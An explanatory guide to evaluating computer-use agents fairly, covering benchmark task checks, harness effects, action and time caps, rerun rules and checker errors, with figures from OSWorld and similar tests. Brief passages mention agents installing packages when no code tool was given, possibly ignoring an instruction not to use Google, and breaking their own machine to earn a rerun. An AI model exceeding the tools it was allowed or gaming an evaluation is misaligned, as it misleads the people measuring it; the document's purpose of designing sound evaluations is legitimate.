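# How to evaluate LLM-driven GUI agents fairly: action budgets, repeated runs and manual verification of outcomes

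## What a GUI agent's success rate measures

A GUI agent, or computer-use agent, is an AI system that operates software through the graphical user interface (GUI), as a person does. It uses a language model that takes in images as well as text, so it can receive screenshots and respond with clicks, typing and scrolling. Developers offer these agents for jobs such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars. They compare agents mainly by success rate, the share of test tasks that an agent completes.

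A GUI agent's success rate depends on the model, but also on which tasks the evaluator chose, what computer the agent worked on, how long it could keep trying, how many attempts it had and who judged the result. Any of these other factors can change the rate by more than the gap between two rival models, though people often read the rate as a measure of the model.

### One task, from instruction to verdict

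Suppose the instruction is "Make the calendar start its weeks on Monday". The evaluator starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that returns to the same state before every attempt. A calendar program is open on its desktop, with weeks set to start on Sunday. The model can't access this desktop directly, so software called the *harness* sends it the instruction and a screenshot, carries out the operations the model outputs, and manages the record of what has happened so far. The model and harness together make up the agent.

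Given the first screenshot, the model requests a click at the menu button's pixel coordinates. That click is an *action*, one operation on the interface. A scroll is also one action, and so is typing a string of text of any length. The harness performs the click, gives the program time to react and takes a new screenshot. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which compares how fast such agents work, puts this round trip at two to three seconds on common set-ups, most of it a fixed pause.

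The new screenshot shows the open menu, and the model requests a click on "Preferences". In the preferences window, it requests three actions at once: click the list marked "Week starts on", type "Monday", and press Enter. Each model response is one *step*, however many actions it contains. The fourth response requests a click on "Save". After one more screenshot, the model requests no more actions and reports that the job is done, and the harness ends the attempt. The whole attempt, from instruction to stop, is a *run*. This run has five steps and six actions. Its record, which includes the screenshots, the actions and the agent's messages, is the *trajectory*.

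The difference between steps and actions is much larger in practice than in this toy case. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on short desktop tasks at its low reasoning setting, it sent an average of 19.1 actions per task in 5.9 batches. The loop that produces such a run is short. In their minimal example, the program takes a screenshot, passes it to the model with the instruction and the history, executes the actions the model returns and adds them to the history. It repeats this until the model returns no actions or the loop reaches its limit, which is 500 rounds by default.

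The agent's closing message is only a claim, so it doesn't establish whether the run succeeded. A *checker* is a program that decides this by inspecting the agent's answer or the machine's final state; here it would open the calendar's settings file and look for "Monday". A *model judge* is a language model that decides from the trajectory. A *grader* is a person who decides from the trajectory or the final state.

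Different ways of judging a run can give different results, even when the task is only to make a calendar's week start on Monday. If the agent doesn't click "Save", the last screenshot still shows "Monday" in the preferences window, so a hasty grader or a model judge may pass the run, but a checker that reads only the calendar's own file will find "Sunday" and fail it. If the agent instead changes the computer's region setting and the calendar follows it, the user has what they wanted, but the same checker will fail the run.

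Aggarwal and colleagues write all this down compactly. A task consists of an environment, its initial state, an instruction and a verification function V. The agent's work yields a trajectory and a final state, and the score of the run is

r = V(trajectory, final state).

Where the verdict is simply pass or fail, r is 1 or 0, and the success rate over n runs is their average:

success rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.

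The model affects the success rate only through the trajectories and final states it helps to produce, because the formula has no term for the model itself. Everything else that shapes those trajectories and states affects the rate in the same way.

### The main test sets, and where scores stand

The best-known test set for desktop work is OSWorld, a collection of tasks on a real Linux desktop with programs such as LibreOffice, GIMP, Thunderbird and Chrome. The median task takes a person about two minutes. OSWorld's checkers score the final state of the machine, not the steps the agent took. According to the research group Epoch AI, about 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes those by reporting that they cannot be done. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a repaired edition, OSWorld-Verified, after the lab had worked through some 300 reported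 faults.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has much longer tasks. It contains 108 workflows, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. One workflow is an expense claim that draws on emails, bank records and an earlier report, and that changes when a new message arrives halfway through. The benchmark scores agents on full completion and, separately, on the share of checkpoints met.

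Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, collected its 300 tasks from 136 sites and had people grade the agents' trajectories. AndroidWorld tests agents on phones, and Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, list it among the test sets for workflows that cross several mobile apps.

On OSWorld-Verified, the leading agents now score above people. Aggarwal and colleagues cite developers' figures of 78.7% to 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, against a human reference of 72.4%. The company Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the results verified by the benchmark's maintainers, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August. The top entry, at 90.2%, was an agent from the firm Intelligence Indeed that could act by writing code as well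 as by clicking. The human figure comes from the original OSWorld study, before the repairs, so the people and the agents did not face quite the same tasks.

OSWorld 2.0 looked far harder when it came out in mid-2026. The best configuration in its paper, Claude Opus 4.8 with several actions allowed per response, completed 20.6% of the workflows and had a partial score of 54.8%. Developers have since reported much higher partial scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 72.6% for that model on the "offline" subset, the tasks that need no internet access. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists partial scores on the offline subset of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1: 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

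A partial score of 89.3% does not show how many workflows the agent finished. In the original paper, the best agent's partial score and its rate of finished workflows were more than 30 points apart. Epoch AI charts the rate of finished workflows, which is the stricter measure.

### How one model gets several scores

GPT-6 Astra appears twice in those figures, at 72.6% and 79.5%, but the two scores come from different benchmark versions and different companies reported them. OpenAI adds in a footnote that its Claude scores on OSWorld 2.0 follow the official settings, and that Anthropic had earlier used modified tasks and grading. So it is hard to tell how much each of these differences contributes to the seven-point gap.

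Dong and colleagues describe a benchmark score as the output of a pipeline. For a GUI agent, the pipeline includes the task, the environment, the agent, the limits on each run, the number of repetitions and the verdict. A change to any of these can change the score even when the model stays the same.

Success rates reported for the same benchmark can come from different sets of tasks, which makes them hard to compare. Epoch AI counts 361 tasks in OSWorld. Aggarwal and colleagues start from 369 and drop those that depend on live public websites, which leaves 295. They then score agents on 50 of these, chosen to keep the ranking of agents close to that on the larger set.

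The **environment** can corrupt a correct action before it reaches the program. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this with an application that logs the input it receives. When they sent keystrokes by one common route, "<" arrived as ">", accented letters vanished, and 11 of 94 supported test cases failed. Live websites can also block an agent. In one run that Dong and colleagues examined, the benchmark recorded a failure after an agent searching for a place to eat met an error page at one search engine and then a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out, at the next.

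Evaluating a GUI agent always means testing a model inside a particular harness, at a particular setting. On the same 50 OSWorld tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort scored 61.8% through a plain connection to the model and 75.6% through Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. At medium effort the order reversed, with 75.6% for the plain connection and 67.6% for Codex. In the verified results that Yutori reproduces, Claude Opus 4.5 shows a similar spread, from 66.0% to 76.3% in agents from four companies and laboratories, though some of these agents could also write code.

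Some harness effects are bugs. Aggarwal and colleagues found that one harness for Google's Gemini models scrolled up when it received a command to scroll down. R&D World, a trade publication, notes that Anthropic obtained its OSWorld figures with a repaired zoom tool and a larger allowance of output tokens (the units of text a model produces), which affects comparisons with its earlier figures. Other effects come from legitimate design choices. In the OSWorld 2.0 paper, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of workflows when allowed one tool call per step and 18.2% when allowed several, while its partial score stayed at about 49%.

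Limits on run length have effects at least as large. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 42.9% on OSWorld-Verified with at most 15 steps per task, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. On the same leaderboard, the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 31.2% with 15 steps, 43.9% with 50 and 41.4% with 100. The extra steps may have given it time to undo correct work, but each of those entries comes from one pass through the test set, and chance would explain a drop of that size just as well.

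A model can respond differently each time to the same instruction, so its score varies by chance, and only repeated runs show by how much. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on the same 50 tasks five times, with the agent's prompt and settings fixed, and got scores between 87.6% and 91.6%. That four-point range, equivalent to two tasks, is small compared with the harness effects above but large compared with the gaps between neighbouring leaderboard entries. Nine of the ten highest entries on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard in August came from a single run.

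The **verdict** can be wrong even when everything else in a run works. Dong and colleagues had language models and people review 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 16, the agent had done the task but the checker had rejected it. In another 7, the task was broken, such as an OSWorld request about the battery level on a virtual machine that has no battery. Together, these are 15.3% of the reviewed failures (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The sample included no runs marked as successes, so it can't be used to estimate how often checkers wrongly pass a run, and correcting for both kinds of error could raise or lower the overall success rate.

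### Agents A and B

We can illustrate these choices by comparing two invented agents, A and B, using made-up numbers. Each agent attempts the same 100 tasks three times, for 300 runs per agent and 600 in all.

For each agent, the evaluator draws up a grid with one row per task and one column per run, and records a verdict in each of the 300 cells. The agent's success rate is the average of all the cells. This average doesn't show how consistently the agent passes each task. An agent that passes half its tasks every time and fails the other half every time has the same success rate as one that passes every task about half the time. Each row represents the same task in both grids, so the evaluator can also compare agents A and B task by task.

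## Choosing tasks, environments and agent software for a like-for-like comparison

Comparing agents A and B task by task only makes sense if both get the same instruction, the same tools and a machine in the same starting state. Each task must also be one that an agent can complete. The evaluator should settle all this before the first run, since a later change would affect only some of the 600 runs.

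### Checking the tasks

Web tasks go out of date quickly. When Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, they drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web, an older collection written for real websites, and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference solution. So they removed tasks with ambiguous instructions, tasks that website changes had made impossible, and tasks on sites protected by CAPTCHAs. The new set of 300 tasks consists of 167 from Mind2Web, 34 from a related collection, 24 that the team rewrote and 75 that it wrote from scratch.

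The surest way to check that a task is feasible is to have a person do it on the system the agents will use. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had an operator do this twice for each of 2,910 short tasks on web pages, such as filtering a table or setting a date picker, and corrected the broken ones. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends replaying at least a sample of tasks before release. One person can try 100 tasks as short as OSWorld's in about a day. Counting the actions that person needs also helps the evaluator set action limits later.

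Tasks that are meant to be impossible need checking too. XLANG Lab marked a request to customise the background of the code editor VS Code as infeasible because the editor has no built-in option for it, but some agents did it by installing an extension.

Ambiguity is harder to judge. One OSWorld task asks the agent to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. The two reviewers at Epoch AI disagreed about whether this made the task unfair. They point out that real users give vague instructions and that a good assistant should be able to guess what they mean. That is a reason to keep some vague tasks, but an agent can then fail because it guessed reasonably but wrongly, even if it had no difficulty with the software. The evaluator can check for ambiguity by asking two people separately what the finished result should look like.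 If their answers differ, the evaluator can reword the task or accept both results.

A feasible, clear task may still be solvable by a shortcut. Developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a widely used set of tasks on 15 websites. Xue and colleagues suspected that many of these tasks required little use of the websites, so they built a deliberately naive agent that only searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. People judged its work on 100 WebVoyager tasks and found that it had solved 51%.

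On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, the same agent solved 22%. It solved nearly half of the easy tasks, which take a person at most five steps, but only 3% of the hard ones, which take eleven or more. An evaluator can easily repeat this test by running a crude agent on the planned tasks. The tasks it passes provide little evidence of whether A or B is better at using websites.

Desktop agents that bypass the graphical interface usually do so with code. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can do about 15% of OSWorld's tasks using only a terminal, and can replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. Its reviewers saw Claude Sonnet 4 install packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness included no tool for running code. This is fine when the evaluator only wants to know whether the agent gets the work done, but a test of how well it uses a graphical interface should leave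 out such tasks or block the terminal.

Agents must also be unable to look up the answers. Guan and colleagues keep each task's target values out of the page's text and out of the hidden structure that some agents read. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering problems, argues that isolating answers from agents has to be "structural rather than instructional", meaning that telling an agent not to look isn't enough.

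### What OSWorld's maintainers had to repair

Careful checking before release doesn't keep a test set reliable for long. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 working hours checking OSWorld before its release in April 2024. Fifteen months later, about ten people needed roughly two months to deal with the faults that users had reported.

Many of these faults came from the live web. Shopping sites and Google's search page blocked agents as bots, Steam timed out, NBA.com refused connections from some regions, and the car rental site Budget.com introduced a CAPTCHA. The team sent some of this traffic through proxies, ran tasks with human-verification checks from a single fixed IP address, and replaced some heavily protected sites with similar ones, for example using Ticketek instead of the ticket seller SeatGeek.

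Other sites had changed their pages, so checkers looked for elements that no longer existed. The team rewrote some of these checkers to inspect the page's URL instead of its internal structure, and flagged the tasks most likely to change again. Some reservation tasks had become impossible as dates passed, so the team also extended booking periods from four months to eight or more.

Some checkers had been wrong from the start. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and its checker rejected a valid way of treating the empty line between them. Another asks the agent to join two data files without saying what to do with the header rows. The team extended such checkers to accept every reasonable result.

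A fault in the set-up can look like a mistake by the agent. In one task, the agent must copy a screenshot "to where my cursor is located" in a document. Before the run, a script opens the document and presses the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor was still loading, the keystrokes could be lost and the agent would start from the wrong place. XLANG Lab noticed that scores depended on the speed of the evaluator's computer. It made the script wait for the file to open, and shrank the virtual machine's disk image because the office software was taking a minute to start.

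Where possible, the team changed the checkers rather than the tasks, to keep new scores close to old ones. But Epoch AI found that about 10% of the instructions had changed again since that release, and that about 10% of tasks still had serious errors. The practical answer is to save one copy of the tasks, machine image and checkers and run both agents on it, because a published score for agent B from last year can't replace a new run.

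Evaluators should also state how many tasks a score covers. According to the *OSWorld* project page, they may leave out eight tasks that need a Google Drive account, so some scores cover 369 tasks and others 361. An agent that passes 80% of the 361 and none of the eight would score 78.3% on the full set.

### Starting every run from the same state

Suppose agent A changes the calendar to start its weeks on Monday, and agent B then gets the same task on the same machine. B can pass by doing nothing, so each run needs a fresh copy of the machine.

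Before each phone-app task in *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) clear the app's data, restore the state the task requires and erase the agent's history. Erasing the history is easy to forget, but if an agent keeps notes between runs, its second attempt benefits from the first, and three runs no longer show how it performs on a task it hasn't seen.

Websites that the evaluator doesn't control can't be reset in this way. Feng and colleagues found that search suggestions and shopping-cart availability in live commercial apps differed between times and devices, so two agents with the same instruction could face different tasks. They built simulated versions of 17 apps, including WeChat, Amazon and YouTube, with data they can restore before every run. Coding agents wrote the apps, and people tested and corrected them.

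Such replicas are repeatable but narrow. Feng and colleagues reproduced only the parts of each app that their tasks use. Xue and colleagues similarly object that full copies of modern websites are so hard to build that sandboxed test sets contain only a few. Saved snapshots of real pages cover more sites, but they are incomplete, and the agent can follow only the recorded route.

The phone maker vivo tests and trains its agents on hundreds of real phones. In the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), vivo's AI lab argues that sandboxes leave out the conditions behind most failures in real use, such as CAPTCHAs, pop-up advertisements, account problems, unstable networks and differing app versions. The lab is mainly discussing training, but the argument applies to testing too. The lab also accepts that real phones are slow to work with and hard to reset, and that results on them are hard to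 verify.

Replicas are usually better for deciding whether agent A is better than agent B, because any difference in the results then comes from the agents or from chance in their behaviour. They are less useful for predicting how often A will succeed for real users. Aggarwal and colleagues dropped the OSWorld tasks that depend on live websites to make their evaluation repeatable. Three reviewers judged each task independently, and the team kept only the tasks that all three approved. The reviewers agreed on 362 of the 369 tasks, so evaluators can apply this criterion consistently.

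If the evaluation has to use live sites, the evaluator should run agents A and B on each task close together in time, from the same region, and alternate which goes first. A redesign or an outage then tends to affect both. If the evaluator tests A in March and B in April, a difference in their scores may come from changes to the sites rather than from the agents.

### Giving both agents the same instructions and tools

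For each task, Xue and colleagues started every agent at the same web address and told it not to use Google Search. This instruction removed the search shortcut only to the extent that agents obeyed it, so an evaluator using such a rule should check the trajectories for violations or block the site.

Codex needed stricter handling because it comes with its own command line. Aggarwal and colleagues put it on a separate machine from the task's desktop. Codex could still run commands on its own machine, but they instructed it to reach the desktop only through the interface the other agents used.

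When the tools have to differ, for instance because one company's product always includes code execution, the evaluator should declare the difference beside the score. The OSWorld-Verified table that Yutori reproduces lists whether an agent could write code, whether it made several attempts and picked one, and whether it received the *accessibility tree*, a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. It also gives the step limit and the number of runs. A full declaration would add the model's reasoning effort, the screenshot size, the system prompt and how much of the history the harness keeps. One harness for the model Kimi K3, for example, keeps only the current screenshot and the two before it, and reduces earlier turns to text.

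### How far the harness and interface move the score

In the earlier figures for GPT-5.6 Luna, the Codex harness completed about seven more of the 50 tasks than the plain connection to the model at low reasoning effort, but about four fewer at medium effort. At high effort, Aggarwal and colleagues found the plain connection ahead by 81.6% to 79.6%, a difference of one task that could easily be chance. An evaluator's choice of harness would therefore have depended on whether they tested at low or medium effort.

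ComponentBench shows how much depends on what the harness lets the model see. Guan and colleagues gave six models the same 2,910 tasks in several forms. In the pixel version, the model got only a screenshot and had to give coordinates for each click. In another version it also got the accessibility tree and could choose elements by number. A third used Browser-Use, a separate harness with richer browser tools. These are the percentages of tasks passed:

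| Model | Pixels only | With accessibility tree | With browser tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 89.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3 | 77.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9 | 83.1 | 87.0 |

GPT-5.4 beats GPT-5 mini by 35 points when both work from pixels and by about three with browser tools, but scores slightly lower with the accessibility tree. The browser-tools results aren't quite like-for-like with the others, because Browser-Use allows up to four actions per step. With a limit of 20 steps, that is up to 80 actions, compared with 20 in the other two setups. The pixel and accessibility-tree versions share a harness and a limit, so comparing them is fairer.

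Tuning a harness can also raise a score without any change to the model. *GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to study failed runs and rewrite the harness code, without changing the six models under test. On 201 OSWorld-Verified tasks held out from this process, the models gained 1.5 to 10.2 points. GPT-5 then gained 13.9 points on WindowsAgentArena, a separate set of Windows tasks, without further tuning. If A's developers have spent months on its harness and B runs in a default one, the comparison partly measures that work. Both harnesses should get similar tuning effort, and neither team should tune on the test tasks.

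Evidence from agents that don't use a graphical interface is more mixed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) analyses three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks and finds that the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in outcomes. But the model explained only 2.7%, and most of the rest came from the tasks and from chance, so a small share doesn't rule out differences that matter. One model did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one harness than in the others. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

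A company's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares such harnesses with Inspect, a general-purpose one, on 570 cases. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its own harness than in Inspect, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its own. The harness probably matters more for GUI agents than for programming agents, since it has to turn the model's output into exact clicks and keystrokes.

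That translation can fail, so it needs a test before the comparison starts. Aggarwal and colleagues used their input-logging application for this. They first sent it scripted actions to test the virtual machine. Then they gave a model a trivial instruction, such as clicking a coloured square, and compared what the model had requested, what the harness had sent and what the application had received. This shows where an error arose:

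- If the request was wrong, the model made the mistake.
- If the request was right but the harness sent something else, the harness is at fault.
- If the harness sent the right input and the application received something different, the fault is in the environment.

A harness for Qwen3.5 released the Ctrl key before clicking and ignored every tool call after the first. Google's Gemini harness typed the name of the F5 key instead of pressing it. After the team fixed these faults and the input faults in the virtual machine, all 94 supported test cases passed five times in a row.

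"Agent A" should stand for a full description of model, harness and settings, such as a named model version at medium effort in a named harness with screenshots only. To learn which model is better, the evaluator can run both in the same harness, although it may suit one model more. To learn which product to buy, the evaluator should instead test each model in its own company's harness. Running both comparisons is better, and if the same model wins both, the result depends less on the choice of harness.

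### Deciding in advance which runs to repeat

Some runs will fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a virtual machine that doesn't start or a dropped connection to the model. Such failures can be very common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of command-line agents, set aside roughly 27% of its initial runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up programs, has 768 scored runs for its main group of agents and lists another 349 that went unscored because of a fault. In 215 of those, the connection to the model failed despite repeated attempts.

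The evaluator needs a written rule for these cases before seeing any scores. The basic rule is to rerun infrastructure failures, report how many there were, and count agent failures as failures. *Async-RBench* (2026) has a strict version, in which only a documented infrastructure fault justifies a rerun. The new run uses the same task and settings, and its score replaces the missing one. Evaluators never choose the best of several valid attempts.

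The difficult part is deciding what counts as infrastructure. *InfraBench* (2026) draws the line at the moment the agent can start work. Before that, a failure leads to a new attempt without a score. After it, the run counts, even if the agent has cut off its own network connection, because otherwise an agent could earn a second chance by breaking its machine. Connections to the model can still drop after that point through no fault of the agent, so a workable rule for A and B might look like this:

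| What happened | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| The machine or the task's set-up failed before the agent received the instruction | Rerun |
| The model provider's service failed, and automatic retries did not help | Rerun |
| The checker crashed | Check the saved final state again; rerun only if that is impossible |
| The agent reached the action or time cap | Score the state it left |
| The agent gave an empty or unreadable response | Count as a failure |
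| The agent crashed a program or broke its own connection | Score the state it left |

*HippoCamp* (2026), a test of agents that search personal files, is more lenient and allows reruns after empty answers, unreadable output and timeouts. These are often the agent's own failures, so this rule gives unreliable agents extra chances. Evaluators also don't need to discard timed-out runs. In *Benchmarks as Software*, 11.8% of these runs had already done enough to pass.

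Removing sites that show CAPTCHAs before testing, as Xue and colleagues did, avoids most of the problem. If a CAPTCHA still appears, dropping the task for both agents keeps the comparison on the same tasks, while rerunning only the blocked agent gives it an extra attempt.

Selective reruns can inflate a score quite easily. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of passing any run, so that it passes 180 of 300 runs and fails 120. The evaluator thinks 24 of the failures look odd and reruns those. About 14 will pass the second time, and the score rises from 60% to nearly 65%. In general, if p is the chance of passing and q is the share of failures that the evaluator reruns once, then

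reported success rate = p + q(1 − p)p.

Rerunning every failure once (q = 1) would raise the score to 84%. The effect is smaller when failures are concentrated in tasks the agent can never do, since those reruns fail too.

Reruns can inflate the score even when every one follows a genuine fault. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a study of agents playing puzzle games, explains that a struggling agent usually takes longer, which gives a service more time to fail. Suppose 60 of 100 runs would have passed without interruptions, but faults interrupt 3 of those 60 and 8 of the 40 that would have failed. That leaves 57 passes. If the 11 replacement runs pass at the usual rate of 60%, they add an average of 6.6 passes, raising the expected score from 60% to 63.6%.

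The study's remedy is to discard and replay all 25 games in a block whenever one run has a fault it can't recover from. This stops an evaluator from picking which runs to replace, but it may not remove the bias towards short runs, because a block survives only if none of its runs is interrupted. If faults occur independently in each run, the bias is as large as when the evaluator keeps replacing single runs until they finish.

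*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* reports the score both ways, which is more informative. In the example, the score is 57% if interrupted runs count as failures and 63.6% if they are replaced, while the true rate is 60%. If A leads B under both methods, the reruns are unlikely to explain its lead. The number of reruns should also be reported separately for each agent, as in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), because an agent that needed far more reruns than its rival had more chances to benefit from them.

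## Setting limits on actions and time

Like a rerun, a longer run gives an agent more chances to succeed, but within the same attempt. An agent that opens the wrong menu can go back and try another if the harness lets it continue. Evaluators therefore set an *action cap*, the number of actions after which the harness stops a run. They usually also need a *time cap*, which stops a run after a set number of minutes.

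### Why runs need a limit, and what the limit cuts off

Some runs would never end on their own. An agent can click slightly beside a folder icon, notice that nothing opened, and keep clicking the same spot. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang's *OSWorld-Human*, a project on how efficiently agents work through OSWorld's tasks, found that loops like this took up 66% of the steps in tasks that failed after 50 or more steps.

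Long failures also cost money. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran a desktop agent on 361 OSWorld tasks to test an alarm that warns when a run is going wrong. The agent's average failure cost 31 cents and its average success less than 9 cents, because failures ran longer. A shared limit also makes results comparable, since an agent allowed 200 steps has an advantage over one allowed 50.

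A cap on actions stops slow runs that would have succeeded, as well as hopeless ones. In *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), one agent took 50 steps, the maximum allowed, and more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder. With a cap of 49, the run would have failed.

This can change which agent comes out ahead. Suppose agents A and B have these results on their 300 runs each:

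| Action cap | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 actions | 186 successes (62%) | 192 successes (64%) |
| 60 actions | 204 successes (68%) | 195 successes (65%) |

B achieves nearly all its successes within 30 actions and gains only three more from the next 30. A is slower but recovers from more of its mistakes, and gains 18. An evaluator would recommend B after testing only at 30 actions, but A after testing only at 60.

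The same thing happens with real models. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, ran five models in their harness, VLAA-GUI, on 361 OSWorld tasks. These are the success rates in percent:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.1 | 71.1 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.6 | 71.0 | 74.9 |
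| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.2 | 63.1 | 68.8 |

Sonnet 4.6 scores more than five points higher than Opus 4.5 at 15 steps, the same at 50 and three points lower at 100. Over the same range, its 12-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro turns into a slight deficit. That deficit is only about three tasks and could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the loss of a 12-point lead.

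### What to count

A cap needs a defined unit, because counting steps and counting model calls can give very different totals. In one successful run that Kumar and colleagues examined in detail, the harness counted 17 steps, but the agent had called its model 50 times. Their agent first checks whether the task is possible, then plans and carries it out. Only an action that needs the mouse or keyboard ends a step, while shell commands and file reads run immediately without ending one. The initial check used 20 model calls within the first step.

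A 100-step cap on this agent limits how much it clicks and types but hardly limits how much code it runs. The VLAA-GUI harness has a similar gap. Its main agent can hand work to a coding helper, which has a separate limit of 20 code executions.

The step limit for a published result can be unclear. Han and colleagues report their score of 77.5% with a limit of 100 steps, but Kumar and colleagues list the same result with a limit of 200. Papers should therefore report the step limit and how steps were counted alongside each score.

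Counting steps favours agents that send several actions at once. For *OSWorld-Human*, two computer science students worked out the shortest route they could find for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. They counted every route twice, first with each action as a separate step, and then with actions grouped wherever one screenshot was enough to perform them all. These are the average lengths for some of the programs:

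| Program | One action per step | Grouped actions |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Operating system settings | 4.9 | 3.8 |

In a spreadsheet, an agent can click a cell, type a formula and fill the column in one step, without looking at the screen in between. Grouping actions this way saves fewer steps in programs where most clicks open a new window. With a cap of 10 steps, an agent that sends one action at a time couldn't finish a spreadsheet task of average length, even if it followed the students' route exactly. An agent that grouped its actions would have four steps to spare.

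Current agents group their actions into batches. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.1 actions in 5.9 batches, so if each batch counted as one step, a cap of 15 steps would allow about 49 actions instead of 15.

Batching saves users time, but the evaluator already captures this by reporting how long tasks take, so the cap doesn't need to reward it again. Counting actions allows both agents the same number of operations on the interface. The evaluator should still record steps and model calls, because they explain much of the time and cost.

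For agents A and B, the evaluator could write down these rules:

| What happens | How it counts |
|---|---|
| A click, double-click, drag, scroll or key combination | One action |
| Typing a string of any length | One action |
| Several actions in one model response | One action for each |
| An action that misses its target or changes nothing | One action |
| A screenshot, or a wait for a page to load | No action, but the clock keeps running |
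| A model response that requests no operation | No action, but the clock keeps running |
| A shell command or script | One action, also listed separately |

Waiting should not count toward the action cap because harnesses handle it differently. Some pause automatically after every action, while others require the model to request a pause. If requested pauses counted, a slow page would use up actions only for agents that have to request pauses. If waiting doesn't count, however, an agent could wait forever without reaching the action cap, which is one reason to set a time cap too.

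There is no fair way to convert commands into an equivalent number of clicks. A single command can rename 200 files, so counting it as one action gives a large advantage to an agent that can use the command line. Counting it as more than one requires guessing how many clicks it replaced. An evaluation that allows commands should report the number of commands alongside the number of actions.

### Choosing the number

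The simplest option is to set the same cap for every task. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stopped agents after 10 steps on each of 75 everyday smartphone tasks, to limit costs and prevent endless loops. This cap was tight, since successful runs with OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 7.2 steps.

The cap may also have hidden a difference between models. When the models received screenshots, o4-mini hit the limit in 7 of 75 runs and GPT-4o in only one, but they succeeded almost equally often, in 25 and 24 runs. Zhang and colleagues noticed that o4-mini corrected itself more often, which takes extra steps. Their description of failures at the limit includes "a correct but slow path". With 20 steps, o4-mini might have been clearly ahead, or it might have repeated itself without making progress.

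OSWorld evaluations have traditionally capped agents at 15, 50 or 100 steps. When XLANG Lab retested models in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on the cap. The agent that Kumar and colleagues tested a year later solved 55.4% of the tasks within 15 steps, 77.0% within 50 and 80.3% within 100. A cap of 15 would be far too low for that agent, but steps 76 to 100 added only 1.1 points.

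A single step limit is much looser for short tasks than for long ones. Feng and colleagues allowed 50 steps for each of AppSim-Bench's 557 phone tasks. Half of these take a person at most five steps, so an agent could use ten times as many and still pass, compared with only twice as many on a task that takes a person 25 steps.

A cap can instead depend on the *reference length*, the number of actions, or steps, a person needed for the task. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the cap at three times the reference length for 1,080 tasks in Chinese phone apps. Searching for Pokémon in the video app Bilibili takes a person four steps, so an agent gets 12. Finding four books in a reading app and following their authors takes a person 31 steps, so an agent gets 93.

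This works badly for tasks that are short only if the user knows where to look. Contacting Bilibili's customer service also takes four steps, but the option is deep in the app, and Wu and colleagues class the task as hard because it requires exploration. Under the rule, the agent gets the same 12 steps as for the simple search. The person who recorded the reference route may have known the app well or tried the task several times, while the agent is seeing it for the first time.

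A cap of three times the reference length is also too low for some agents. In AppSim-Bench, successful runs took on average 2.15 times as many actions as the human reference. The average was 1.56 for GPT-5.4, 4.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.60 for V-Droid, an agent built for phones. Four of the 19 agents averaged more than three, so the cap would have turned some of their successes into failures.

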